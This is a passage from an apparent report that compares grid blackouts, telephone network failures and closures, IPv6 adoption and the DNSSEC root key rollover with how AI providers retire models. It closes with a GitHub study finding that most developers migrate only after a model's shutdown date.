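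FirstEnergy's computers were still sending accurate data to its neighbours, so outsiders could see problems that FirstEnergy's own operators could not. AEP phoned again at 15:19 to confirm that the shared line had disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there was no problem because there were no alarms. The operators also rarely passed such clues to one another. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one worked across the hall. An operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick," at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

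A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, was supposed to catch what a single utility missed. Its main tool for estimating the state of the grid gave a bad result at about 12:15. An analyst switched off the schedule that ran the tool automatically every five minutes, then found and fixed the problem, but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch. By the time colleagues noticed, a line in another coordinator's area had failed, and the tool still listed that line as working. The tool returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

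Once FirstEnergy's staff knew about the alarm failure, they considered a complete restart of the control system. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and a restart would temporarily leave them with even less information. They did not establish until that night, in a support call with the manufacturer, that a complete restart was the only available remedy. FirstEnergy was still relying on the system, which had last had a major update in 1998, although it had decided well before August to replace it.

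The software was only one cause of the blackout. Three major lines touched trees and failed because FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. All three lines were within their emergency ratings, one of them at only 44 percent. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that wrote the reliability rules, places the responsibility on organisations and people rather than on the alarm program or the trees. The case also does not show how common silent alarm failures are. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, and those failures came to light only because this one preceded a blackout. Other utilities may have had similar failures on days when no line touched a tree.

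### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls this the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

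Grid operators keep voltage within limits by managing reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but raises voltage when equipment produces it and lowers voltage when equipment absorbs it. Shortly after noon, power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe began to swing back and forth. The Spanish and French operators cut exports and reconnected lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the swings. The operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand and did not have time to do so. Sculley and colleagues' warning about entanglement in machine learning would also apply here, because fixing one fault made another more likely.

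Voltage rose quickly from 12:32. Large solar and wind plants were reducing their output, and Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less as they generated less. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced absorption and raised the voltage, which triggered further disconnections. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

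The Spanish operators had less than 90 seconds to notice their problem, whereas FirstEnergy's had well over an hour. In Spain, the important faults were already in place before the emergency began. Some generators had safety settings that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the required delay. Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Several large conventional generators had also not been controlling voltage as they should. Neither problem cut off any customers on an ordinary day. That morning, the operators had calculated that the grid could survive the loss of any single major component, but their calculations could not account for many generators disconnecting together.

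Rooftop solar panels added to the problem. Local network companies could not monitor these small systems in real time, and many of the systems switched themselves off as the voltage rose. Homes that had been using their own solar power then drew on the grid, which accounts for part of a 317-megawatt rise in demand on local networks just before the collapse. The panel recommends urgent study of how such equipment behaves, and a check after every unexplained generator disconnection in normal operation, so that engineers can find wrong settings before an emergency occurs.

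Investigators had trouble getting data about the grid even after the blackout. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portugal and France handed over their data promptly, but several Spanish network and generating companies did not provide good-quality data, and some was still missing when the investigating panel wrote its first report. The panel has since proposed a permanent data-sharing arrangement so that legal negotiations do not delay the next investigation.

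### Load shedding

Grid operators can sometimes save a failing grid by load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers so that demand falls to what the remaining equipment can carry. They can order it themselves or leave it to automatic devices. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the whole grid drops. Automatic devices at substations detect the drop and cut off blocks of customers the utility chose beforehand.

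Utilities prepare for emergencies largely by deciding who will lose power first. FirstEnergy had a plan for this, which it updated every year. It would first call on customers who had agreed by contract to reduce their use, then appeal to the public and lower the voltage, and finally disconnect customers in rotation. But the plan was for energy shortages, which develop slowly. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send staff to disconnect the rest.

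On 14 August 2003 the operators had both the authority and the duty to shed load. The Task Force concluded that by about 15:46 only dropping at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and that it may already have been too late. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. The Task Force's simulations, based on detailed measurements of the grid that day, indicate that shedding 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the decisive line in service. Nobody shed any load, because for most of the afternoon the operators did not know that they had an emergency. They had learned their work on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training.

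In Spain and Portugal, the automatic load-shedding devices worked as designed, but the grid still collapsed. Engineers had built them for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, whereas the disconnections began with high voltage. Shedding load can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up and the disconnected customers' equipment no longer absorbs reactive power. Current schemes also often cut off rooftop solar along with the homes beneath it, which removes generation the grid needs. The panel wants the schemes to respond to fast voltage changes as well, and it recommends regular joint drills for grid operators, local networks and power producers. Load shedding was the wrong remedy for the fault in Iberia, whereas in the Ohio blackout nobody used it.

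### Black start

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start their pumps and controls. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start without it, a procedure called black start. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, explains that operators cannot restore everything at once because generation and demand must stay in balance throughout. The first stations energise nearby lines, and operators add other stations and groups of customers in small steps. This produces separate "islands" of live grid, which operators enlarge and eventually join.

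Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in this way from inside, and also from outside, using lines from France and Morocco. Several of the internal attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and neighbouring zones had to re-energise those regions. Voice communications failed at some local networks and power stations, and uncontrollable solar generation disturbed some of the islands. Portugal restored its grid shortly after midnight. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it had energised all its substations by 4:00 and restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7:00.

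The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, later examined the restart separately from the causes of the blackout. It judged the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process. Some power stations named in the contingency plans were not able to run when needed, and operators had to use others. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to make sure scheduled outages at these stations do not coincide. The European panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication independent of the public telephone networks.

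Great Britain can count on less outside help than Spain received, because its links to the continent carry direct current, which can deliver power but gives a restarting grid less support with voltage and frequency. *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* describes how NESO, the British grid operator, prepares for a restart. NESO pays selected power stations and interconnectors to be ready, agrees joint plans with network companies in seven regions, tests the providers and holds a cross-industry exercise every year. By 31 December 2026 it must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Spain, which has alternating-current links to its neighbours, restored power faster than that in 2025. Without such links, a British restart could take much longer than Spain's even if every plan worked.

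Restarting the grids cost far less than the blackouts themselves. The CNMC set the cost of restoring the Spanish system at €38.7 million, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026), and customers will pay it through their bills.

### Voluntary and mandatory rules

In November 1965 a blackout cut off power to some 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The industry responded by founding NERC in 1968 to write reliability rules, which utilities followed voluntarily. In 2003 NERC had no standard for clearing trees from transmission lines or for calculating how much power a line could safely carry. FirstEnergy's tree trimming was within common industry practice, and a study for the Task Force concluded that common practice was not good enough. Because the rules were voluntary, it had been hard to ask utilities for more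 than most of them already did.

The Task Force's first demand was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies NERC oversaw, as ACHR News' *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout* (2004) reports. Regulators already had some power to act. *Power Blackout*, a federal list of measures taken after the event, records a December 2003 order requiring FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of Ohio's grid. Congress provided for enforceable standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in 2007, almost four years after the blackout. North America has not had a blackout on that scale since. This is only weak evidence that the law helped, because such blackouts were already rare and monitoring equipment has also improved.

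The Iberian blackout shows that binding rules can fail too. Spanish rules required large conventional generators to keep their reactive power close to a reference value at least 75 percent of the time. Several did not, and faced no economic consequences. The panel recommended that national regulators monitor whether their rules work and use incentives and penalties, but its recommendations are voluntary.

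Spain is moving slowly towards penalties for the blackout. The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica, which the president of their association says ignored repeated warnings about voltage control, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The utilities have an obvious interest in that account, and the CNMC has opened cases against several of them as well. It classed three cases as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The first fines it has proposed, 19 months after the blackout, are for minor breaches. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) gives the maximum fine for such breaches as €600,000. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and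 has left Red Eléctrica's until last, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports.

NESO describes a quicker form of enforcement. Great Britain requires every kind of generator, including wind and solar, to provide voltage control, and tests this before connection and periodically afterwards. A generator that fails a test can be kept disconnected until it complies, so its owner loses income immediately, even if the fault has never contributed to a blackout.

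## Evidence from telephone networks and technical standards

Telephone companies, like grid operators, have to repair a system while people are using it. Their exchanges have run on software for decades, so one mistake can recur in every copy of the program. They have also deliberately closed whole networks, and only then discovered who relied on them. The internet is a useful comparison because it rests on technical standards, which are published rules that anyone can build into a machine. Unlike a network, which its owner can switch off, a standard can't be recalled from the machines that already follow it.

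### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls on AT&T's network failed to go through. Service returned to normal at 11:30 that night (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). AT&T carried more than 70 percent of US long-distance traffic at the time. Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995), a student paper based on press and book accounts, puts the blocked calls at over 50 million and AT&T's own losses at more than $60 million.

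The network had 114 large computer-controlled switches. They used a separate signalling network to exchange messages about which calls were coming and which switches could take them. When a switch detected a problem in itself, it reset within seconds while the others routed calls around it. This design protected the network well as long as switches failed one at a time.

In December 1989 AT&T installed an update on all 114 switches to speed up the handling of certain messages. Burke traces the failure to one misplaced "break" instruction in the update's C code. The program should have left a small inner test and then processed the message. But "break" in C leaves the whole surrounding block, so the program skipped the processing and went on to later work that overwrote data the switch needed. This happened only when two messages from the same neighbouring switch arrived less than a hundredth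 of a second apart. The update had passed AT&T's tests and run through the busy Christmas season without trouble.

The failure then spread in five steps:

1. A switch in New York detected a problem, told the others to stop sending it calls and reset itself, which took four to six seconds.
2. It came back and began sending out the calls that had piled up. A neighbouring switch received the first message and started to update its records to show New York as working.
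3. A second message arrived before the neighbour had finished, and the faulty instruction made it overwrite its own data.
4. The neighbour's error-checking software detected the damage, handed the work to a backup processor and began a reset. The backup ran the same software, received another pair of closely spaced messages and shut down too.
5. Once the neighbour recovered, it sent out its own backlog in a burst, which upset other switches in the same way.

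Accounts differ on what started the New York reset. Burke describes a routine self-test that showed the switch was close to its load limit. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, reports that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, blamed an internal problem in equipment connecting the switch to its trunk lines. Seese was better placed to know, but the disagreement matters little because a reset at any other busy switch could have set off the same sequence.

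FirstEnergy's backup server failed in 2003 because it inherited a stalled program from the main one. AT&T's case was worse in one respect, because recovering spread the fault. The managers' standard procedures did not work, and the network settled down only when traffic fell late in the evening. Because AT&T owned every switch, it could repair them all without asking anyone, but it had also been able to install the faulty software on all of them within weeks. If it had left the old software on half the switches for a few months, those switches would probably have kept working.

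Splitting a network among several companies does not remove this risk if they buy the same component. In 1991 similar outages hit local telephone companies in several parts of the United States. One outage cut off a million Bell of Pennsylvania customers. Time's *Communications Disconnected Part 2* reports that the affected areas all used the same kind of signalling system, and that its maker, DSC Communications, admitted flaws in the software. Banks that all use one AI model are exposed in the same way, even if they share nothing else.

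The AT&T failure was rare, as Burke stresses, and easy to notice. Warning signals appeared in the control centre within seconds, and callers heard a busy signal or a recorded message. The failure is good evidence of how identical copies fail together, but because it was noticed so quickly, it does not show how long a less obvious fault in such a network could last.

### The Carterfone decision

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T decided what its customers could connect to its lines. Its published terms of service, called a tariff, prohibited attachments that the telephone company had not supplied. Customers rented their telephones, most of which were made by AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric.

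Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device let people with two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user laid an ordinary handset in a cradle that passed the sound in both directions, so no wire connected the device to AT&T's equipment. AT&T warned customers that using one broke the tariff. Carter sued, and the court referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

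AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network's quality without control over everything attached to it. In June 1968, the FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable and unlawful. Customers could connect any device that did not harm the network, and AT&T could protect itself by setting technical standards. Instead of Carter needing AT&T's permission, AT&T now had to show that a device caused damage.

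AT&T's new terms still discouraged competitors by requiring customers to rent a protective unit from the telephone company and put it between the line and any outside equipment. During the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration scheme. A manufacturer had its product tested against published limits, and customers could then plug it into a standard jack. Customers began using answering machines, fax machines and computer modems from many makers on lines that AT&T had once reserved for its own products.

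This resembles the shared interface in the 100-firm example. The standard jack let customers replace equipment at their end of the line, such as a poor telephone, without waiting for anyone else or getting AT&T's consent. But they still depended on AT&T for the line itself. It took separate legal battles to bring competition to long-distance calls and to break up AT&T in 1984.

Openness also had a drawback that became clear only much later. While a telephone company owned the equipment on its lines, it could find out what a change would affect. Once customers could buy equipment in a shop, the company knew who paid for each line but often not what was plugged into it. The "undeclared consumers" that Sculley and colleagues describe in machine learning arise in the same way, when others can use an output without telling its owner. In the next two cases, network owners had to find such users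 before they could close a network.

### Closing Australia's 3G networks

Australia's three mobile operators, Telstra, Optus and TPG Telecom, closed their 3G networks to reuse the radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. Telstra gave almost five years' notice, which was plenty of time to buy a new phone, but the search for phones and machines that would stop working began far too late.

The problem with phones arose because 4G carries data and has no built-in way to make calls. Phones need extra software for that, and operators set it up differently. The Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee's *Interim Report* (2024) explains that some early 4G phones would lose all calls when 3G closed, which their owners would soon notice. Others would still make ordinary calls over 4G but depended on 3G to reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. The government's communications department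 thought there might be more than 300,000 of these phones. Their owners had no way to test for the fault and would discover it only when they called for help in an emergency.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Telstra announces that it will close 3G in 2024 |
| June 2023 | The department first hears that some phones will be unable to call Triple Zero |
| January 2024 | TPG completes its closure |
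| February 2024 | The full extent of the emergency-call problem emerges |
| July 2024 | Operators count nearly 900,000 affected devices; the department has only just contacted the lift industry |
| August 2024 | Telstra and Optus postpone their closures to 28 October |
| 28 October 2024 | Both networks close, and operators block about 276,000 devices |
| 24 September 2025 | An emergency call from a Samsung phone fails in Wentworth Falls, New South Wales |
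| 20 October 2025 | Telstra reports a fault in some older Samsung phones to the authorities |

Phones made up fewer than half of the devices that operators counted in July 2024. Close to half a million were other devices, including water and electricity meters, farm sensors, medical alarms and the emergency phones in lifts. An operator could see that something was using its network but often could not tell what it was or who relied on it. For example, its customer might be the maker of a medical alarm rather than the person wearing it. A consumer group estimated that about 200,000 medical alarms depended on 3G. Surveyors told the committee that the operators and the government were surprised to learn that surveying was affected. Replacing a surveyor's controller cost about A$15,000, and some firms had to spend in one year what they had planned to spend over ten.

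Operators contacted phone users by text message, email, letter and recorded announcement. Optus sent more than 2.6 million messages to affected customers, and Telstra set up a number that people could text to check a phone. To reach the owners of other devices, operators had to go through manufacturers and advertising. The Senate committee's final report describes a joint campaign called "Check Your Tech" and its supporting hotlines. These methods reached people who already suspected a problem, but worked less well for owners of fire alarms or vending machines who did not know that the devices contained a mobile connection.

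The government's strongest measure was to make operators block phones that could not call Triple Zero, even if every other function still worked. The rule made a hidden fault obvious, because a person whose phone stops working altogether replaces it. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) notes that operators had never had to identify such phones on their networks before. Operators blocked 276,000 devices, under 1 percent of the more than 30 million mobile phones in use.

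Blocking phones also caused errors, and in 2026 the Australian regulator revised the rule, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero*. Tests and experience had shown that operators could make some of the phones compatible, and that others had failed to connect only because of a temporary network problem. Parker, a technology commentator who had warned the Senate about 4G calling in 2024, had also written to a government review about the rule's unintended effects. A blocked phone is a visible failure, which is easier to correct than a silent one, but someone whose working phone is blocked by mistake may have no phone in an emergency.

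The operators' search also missed a fault in some older Samsung phones that worked normally on Telstra or Optus. A phone that loses its own network should switch to any other it can find for an emergency call. iTnews' *Samsung triple zero firmware issue set to grow as inquiry nears* explains that the built-in software on these models instead directed such calls to TPG's Vodafone 3G network, which had already closed. The calls therefore failed only when Telstra and Optus were both out of reach. Checking whether a phone could make a 4G call would not have revealed the fault.

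Two deaths brought the fault to public attention. TPG told a Senate inquiry that both were possibly linked to it, SBS News' *TPG reveals second possible fatality linked to triple-zero failure* reports, but neither death proves that the fault killed someone. In the Wentworth Falls case, the Department of Infrastructure could not establish who had made the calls or whether they came before or after the person died. The department's questions about the failed call still led operators to investigate and find the fault. Samsung later said that 1.6 million phones had received a corrective update and about 98,000 active ones still needed it, according to iTnews' *Samsung*. The operators told the department that roughly 49,000 phones could not take the update and would have to be blocked.

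Some people in rural areas had also come to depend on 3G coverage that nobody had promised them. Hills or a signal booster could bring in a signal beyond the edge of the operators' coverage maps, and farmers had placed weather stations and shearing huts where it happened to work. Telstra compared its mapped coverage before and after the closure, drove thousands of hours of road tests and hired an outside auditor to do the same, but none of this protected farmers whose reception had never been on the map. A deployer that relies on undocumented behavior in an AI model takes a similar risk when the model changes.

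Australian ministers had used firmer powers before. In 2007 the government barred Telstra from closing an older mobile network until the minister was satisfied that its replacement offered equal coverage and service. The minister at first withheld approval, and Telstra could close the network only after 28 April 2008. In 2024 the government imposed no such condition, and the operators set the new date themselves. The Senate committee concluded that the extra two months had been too short to resolve the outstanding problems. Short notice may not fully explain those problems, however. A Telstra executive said afterwards that a longer notification period would have helped, but the operators had already had four years before they understood the emergency-call fault, and an earlier inventory would have helped more than a later closure date.

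### Closing the UK's analogue telephone lines

The UK is closing a much older network, its analogue telephone lines. These lines carry a voice as an electrical signal and also bring power from the exchange, so a simple telephone works in a power cut. The digital replacement usually runs through a router that needs mains electricity. Many telecare alarms, which let an elderly or disabled person call a monitoring centre by pressing a pendant, rely on the analogue signal. The UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan* estimates that 2 million people use telecare and warns that some of their devices will not work reliably on digital lines.

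Telephone companies began moving customers to digital landlines before they knew which of them had telecare alarms. In December 2023, after alarms had failed in serious incidents, the largest companies agreed to stop moving people without their consent until they could protect them better. BT, which runs most of the network, later moved its deadline from December 2025 to 31 January 2027. Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines* cites the difficulty of dealing with telecare users as one reason. In December 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for not properly identifying many telecare customers and for disconnecting some who did not respond to its messages about the switch.

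Identifying alarm users meant combining lists from different organisations. Telephone companies knew their customers' addresses, while councils and alarm companies knew who had a pendant. The Rural Services Network's *Over 3 Million UK Households Move To Digital Landlines* reports that, by BT's count, 99 percent of local authorities had signed agreements to share such data. These agreements do not guarantee a complete list, because a family can buy an alarm without telling the council. The government paid for a 2025 survey of how ready councils were, but only about 42 percent of the relevant authorities replied, according to the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover*.

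The UK government therefore added a check at the moment of change. Under its plan, a telephone company should move a telecare user only after the company, the alarm's supplier, the service that answers the alarm or the customer has confirmed that the alarm works on the new line. Openreach (2025), the BT subsidiary that maintains the lines, moved more than a thousand telecare users in a pilot and then opened the service nationally in October 2025, about 15 months before the deadline. An engineer who tests the alarm in the home can catch a problem that no central list would reveal, but this takes a visit for each user.

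Delaying the switch to digital phone lines protected people whose alarms might fail on the new lines, but it also kept them on an analogue network that was becoming less reliable. Faults on the old network rose by 45 percent in 2024 and spare parts were no longer available, according to the UK government's *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak*. Which?, the consumer organisation, cites an Ofcom estimate that 5.2 million residential customers still used the old network in December 2024.

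A replacement device can also depend on a network that is due to close. The Digital Communities APPG, a group of members of parliament, warned that some households had already bought new telecare devices that connect through 2G or 3G mobile networks, which operators are shutting down as well. These households would have to replace their devices a second time.

In April 2026 Openreach began telling broadband and phone providers about a new pilot of "Emergency Voice Access" lines (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*). In September it set out the next stage of its preparations, including measures for after the January 2027 deadline for switching off the analogue phone network (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). The telecoms minister wrote to the heads of BT, Virgin Media and KCOM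 seeking assurances that they would complete the switch-off safely (Telecompaper, 2026, *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown*). That deadline still stood in November, when Moore (2026, *Openreach*) urged readers to check their connections.

The owners of the British and Australian networks both had the power to set a closure date, and both postponed it. The main obstacle was the hidden dependents, followed by the cost to each of them of replacing equipment. Users did not hold up either closure by waiting for one another to switch, although the theory of increasing returns suggests they would. AI providers that retire a model give notice in months rather than years, as the next section describes.

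### Why IPv6 has not replaced IPv4

Every device that communicates over the internet uses a numerical address. Under IPv4, the version of the addressing rules in general use since the 1980s, each address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers realised by the early 1990s that this would not be enough. In December 1995 they published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, which uses 128 binary digits and allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses.

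A computer that uses only IPv4 cannot exchange data directly with one that uses only IPv6. IPv6's designers expected networks to run both versions for a while and then turn IPv4 off, but nobody had the authority to set the date. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the standards, does not control the networks that use them.

A network that adds IPv6 must keep IPv4 while its customers still want to reach anything that lacks IPv6. It bears the costs of running both systems and saves little until it can drop the old one. In the example of the 100 firms, leaving became worthwhile once 30 others had left. A network that wants to drop IPv4 altogether has to wait until almost everyone else has adopted IPv6, unless it can translate between the two.

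Engineers also found ways to make IPv4 last. The most important was network address translation, in which a router lets many devices share one public address. A household can do this with ten devices, and a mobile operator can do it for thousands of customers. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, yet the internet kept growing, because companies shared addresses and bought spare ones from each other. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, about $44 a year, which is too little to force most customers to rebuild their systems.

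Google measures how many of its users reach it over IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol. The share was below 1 percent in June 2012, when many large websites and internet providers turned on IPv6 together. In late 2025, thirty years after the first specification, it was between 45 and 50 percent. This counts people who can use IPv6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that less than a third of the requests that could have used IPv6 in 2025 did so. Nearly all people who can use IPv6 can still use IPv4, the old version, so the share that has given up IPv4 is far smaller than either figure.

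IPv6 adoption has risen gradually, without the surge expected from increasing returns once enough networks had switched. Differences between networks suggest that each network's own costs mattered a lot. Reliance Jio in India, which launched its mobile service in 2016 with few IPv4 addresses and no old network to convert, used IPv6 from the start. T-Mobile in the United States gave phones only IPv6 addresses and translated their traffic to reach sites that only supported IPv4, much as some building owners in New York installed converters to keep their direct-current motors. Companies with plenty of IPv4 addresses had less reason to switch.

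Governments can order networks to adopt IPv6 only within their own jurisdictions, so no single government can set a date for the whole internet to drop IPv4. In 2020 the US government told its agencies to have at least 80 percent of the networked equipment on federal systems using IPv6 alone by the end of September 2025, but the order did not cover private companies. An operator such as Telstra can end its 3G service by turning off its transmitters, whether or not every user is ready, but nobody can shut down IPv4 that way.

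This has protected people who depend on old equipment. A machine that supports only IPv4 still works, and nobody has had to trace its owner before a deadline, but everyone else has to keep supporting IPv4. The QWERTY layout likewise has no owner who could withdraw it. Open-weight AI models share part of this problem, whereas a hosted model is more like 3G because its owner can end the service.

### Changing the internet's root security key

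The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as a web address into the numerical address that computers need. A resolver, usually a machine at the user's internet provider, looks up the address. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers so that a resolver can reject forgeries. Each signature relies on a key at the level above, up to a single root key managed by ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

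Each resolver that checks signatures holds a copy of the public part of the root key. If ICANN starts signing with a new key and a resolver has only the old one, it rejects every answer, and its users can no longer reach websites by name. Unlike the designers of IPv6, ICANN can order a change, but it does not control the machines that have to accept it. It has no contract with most of the people who run them and often does not know who they are.

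ICANN planned to replace the DNS root key for the first time on 11 October 2017. It published the new key in July so that resolvers could learn it automatically. Under the standard procedure, a resolver that sees a new key signed by the old one waits 30 days before trusting it. Newer resolver software had just begun to report which keys it trusted. In September, these reports suggested that around 5 percent of reporting resolvers still had only the old key, and ICANN postponed the change two weeks before it was due.

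ICANN could tell from the reports that there was a problem, but not whom to contact. Each report carried a network address, which could belong to a home router or change from day to day, and most resolvers ran older software that sent no reports. ICANN also could not tell whether a resolver served one person or a million. Researchers later traced many of the worrying reports to a single VPN program that had the old key built in. No one had recorded that the program depended on the key, and its users did not know they were running a resolver.

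ICANN spent the following year contacting operators and studying the reports, and prepared a way to return to the old key if too many users lost service. It changed the key on 11 October 2018. An Irish internet provider, eir, had an outage soon afterwards that observers connected with the new key, but there was no widespread disruption. CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019) credits the outreach and the work of people who measure the internet. The delay gave them time to prepare, but it is unclear how many users would have lost service in 2017, since nobody could measure that then either.

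In January 2019, three months after the switch, ICANN revoked the old key. Requests for the root's keys unexpectedly rose sharply instead of falling, because certain resolvers kept asking for them repeatedly. The surge ended in March, when ICANN removed the revoked key from the published set. The extra requests did not stop the service, but they showed that retiring an old component could cause trouble even after its replacement was working.

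ICANN scheduled the second change for 11 October 2026, after delays it attributed to the pandemic and new security hardware. It published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months ahead, whereas the original plan for the first change had allowed about three months. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Initial Observations* explains that the long period gave slow resolvers time to accept the key automatically, through a software update, or by hand. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the official timetable, adds that software makers often include current keys in their regular updates, which helps resolvers that never complete the automatic procedure.

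By July 2026 more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers had the new key, close to the level before the successful change in 2018. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe the work as largely invisible to the public. The July figure measures readiness before the switch and again leaves out resolvers that do not report. The reporting resolvers without the key could serve very few people or a great many. ICANN had at least found a way to check whether machines it did not own were ready, which the Australian operators could not do with a lift phone or a medical alarm.

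## What happens when AI providers retire a model

When an AI provider retires a model, every program that still calls it gets an error. The developer has to switch the program to another model, which usually takes only a few lines of code. Yet in public code, an estimated four out of five developers who made this change made it after the shutdown date. The new model may also behave differently from the old one, and few developers leave any sign that they tested for this.

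### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image generators, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*, though an earlier policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months. Users of Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in June 2025, whereas users of Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days in November 2026. According to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), Google names the earliest date on which it might shut down a generally available model and sets the exact date later.

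Providers do not always keep to these periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six its policy promises. A user complained of a shutdown "without required notice" in the title of a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum. The announcement concerned the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use a model. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February (OpenAI, 2026).

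The shutdown date can also depend on who hosts the model. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own dates for Claude models, and DigitalOcean, another cloud host, may adjust its notice periods to fit the model maker's schedule. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

Providers seldom cite a fault in a model as the reason for retiring it. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to switch models and cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It has committed to preserving the weights, so it could in principle bring a model back. These routine retirements still matter for correcting faults, because a provider that withdrew a faulty model would rely on the same developers to react.

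### A study of migrations in public code

Many programmers publish their projects on GitHub, a site that records each change, called a commit, with a short message explaining it. Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in South Korea, searched these messages for the names of retired models together with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. After removing commits that moved a program to the retired model from an even older one, Kim matched 5,139 to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

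Two researchers from Kim's group then independently labeled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62 percent of the sample to be genuine migrations. The rest included updates to lists of available models and commits that only mentioned the model's name. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the matched commits overstated how often developers migrated before the shutdown.

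Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the share of its sample that was genuine. This raised the share of commits made after the shutdown from 72 percent to an estimated 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose 72 of 100 matched commits came after the shutdown and 28 before it. If 54 of the late ones and 12 of the early ones are genuine, the late share becomes 54 out of 66, or 82 percent.

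### Most migrations came after the shutdown

The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, only 9 percent happened within a week of the shutdown and 55 percent within three months. Projects that many GitHub users had starred migrated no faster than obscure ones.

The table shows the uncorrected share of late migrations for each retirement with at least 20 commits and a known notice period.

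| Retired model or service | Provider | Days' notice | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 53 | 98% |
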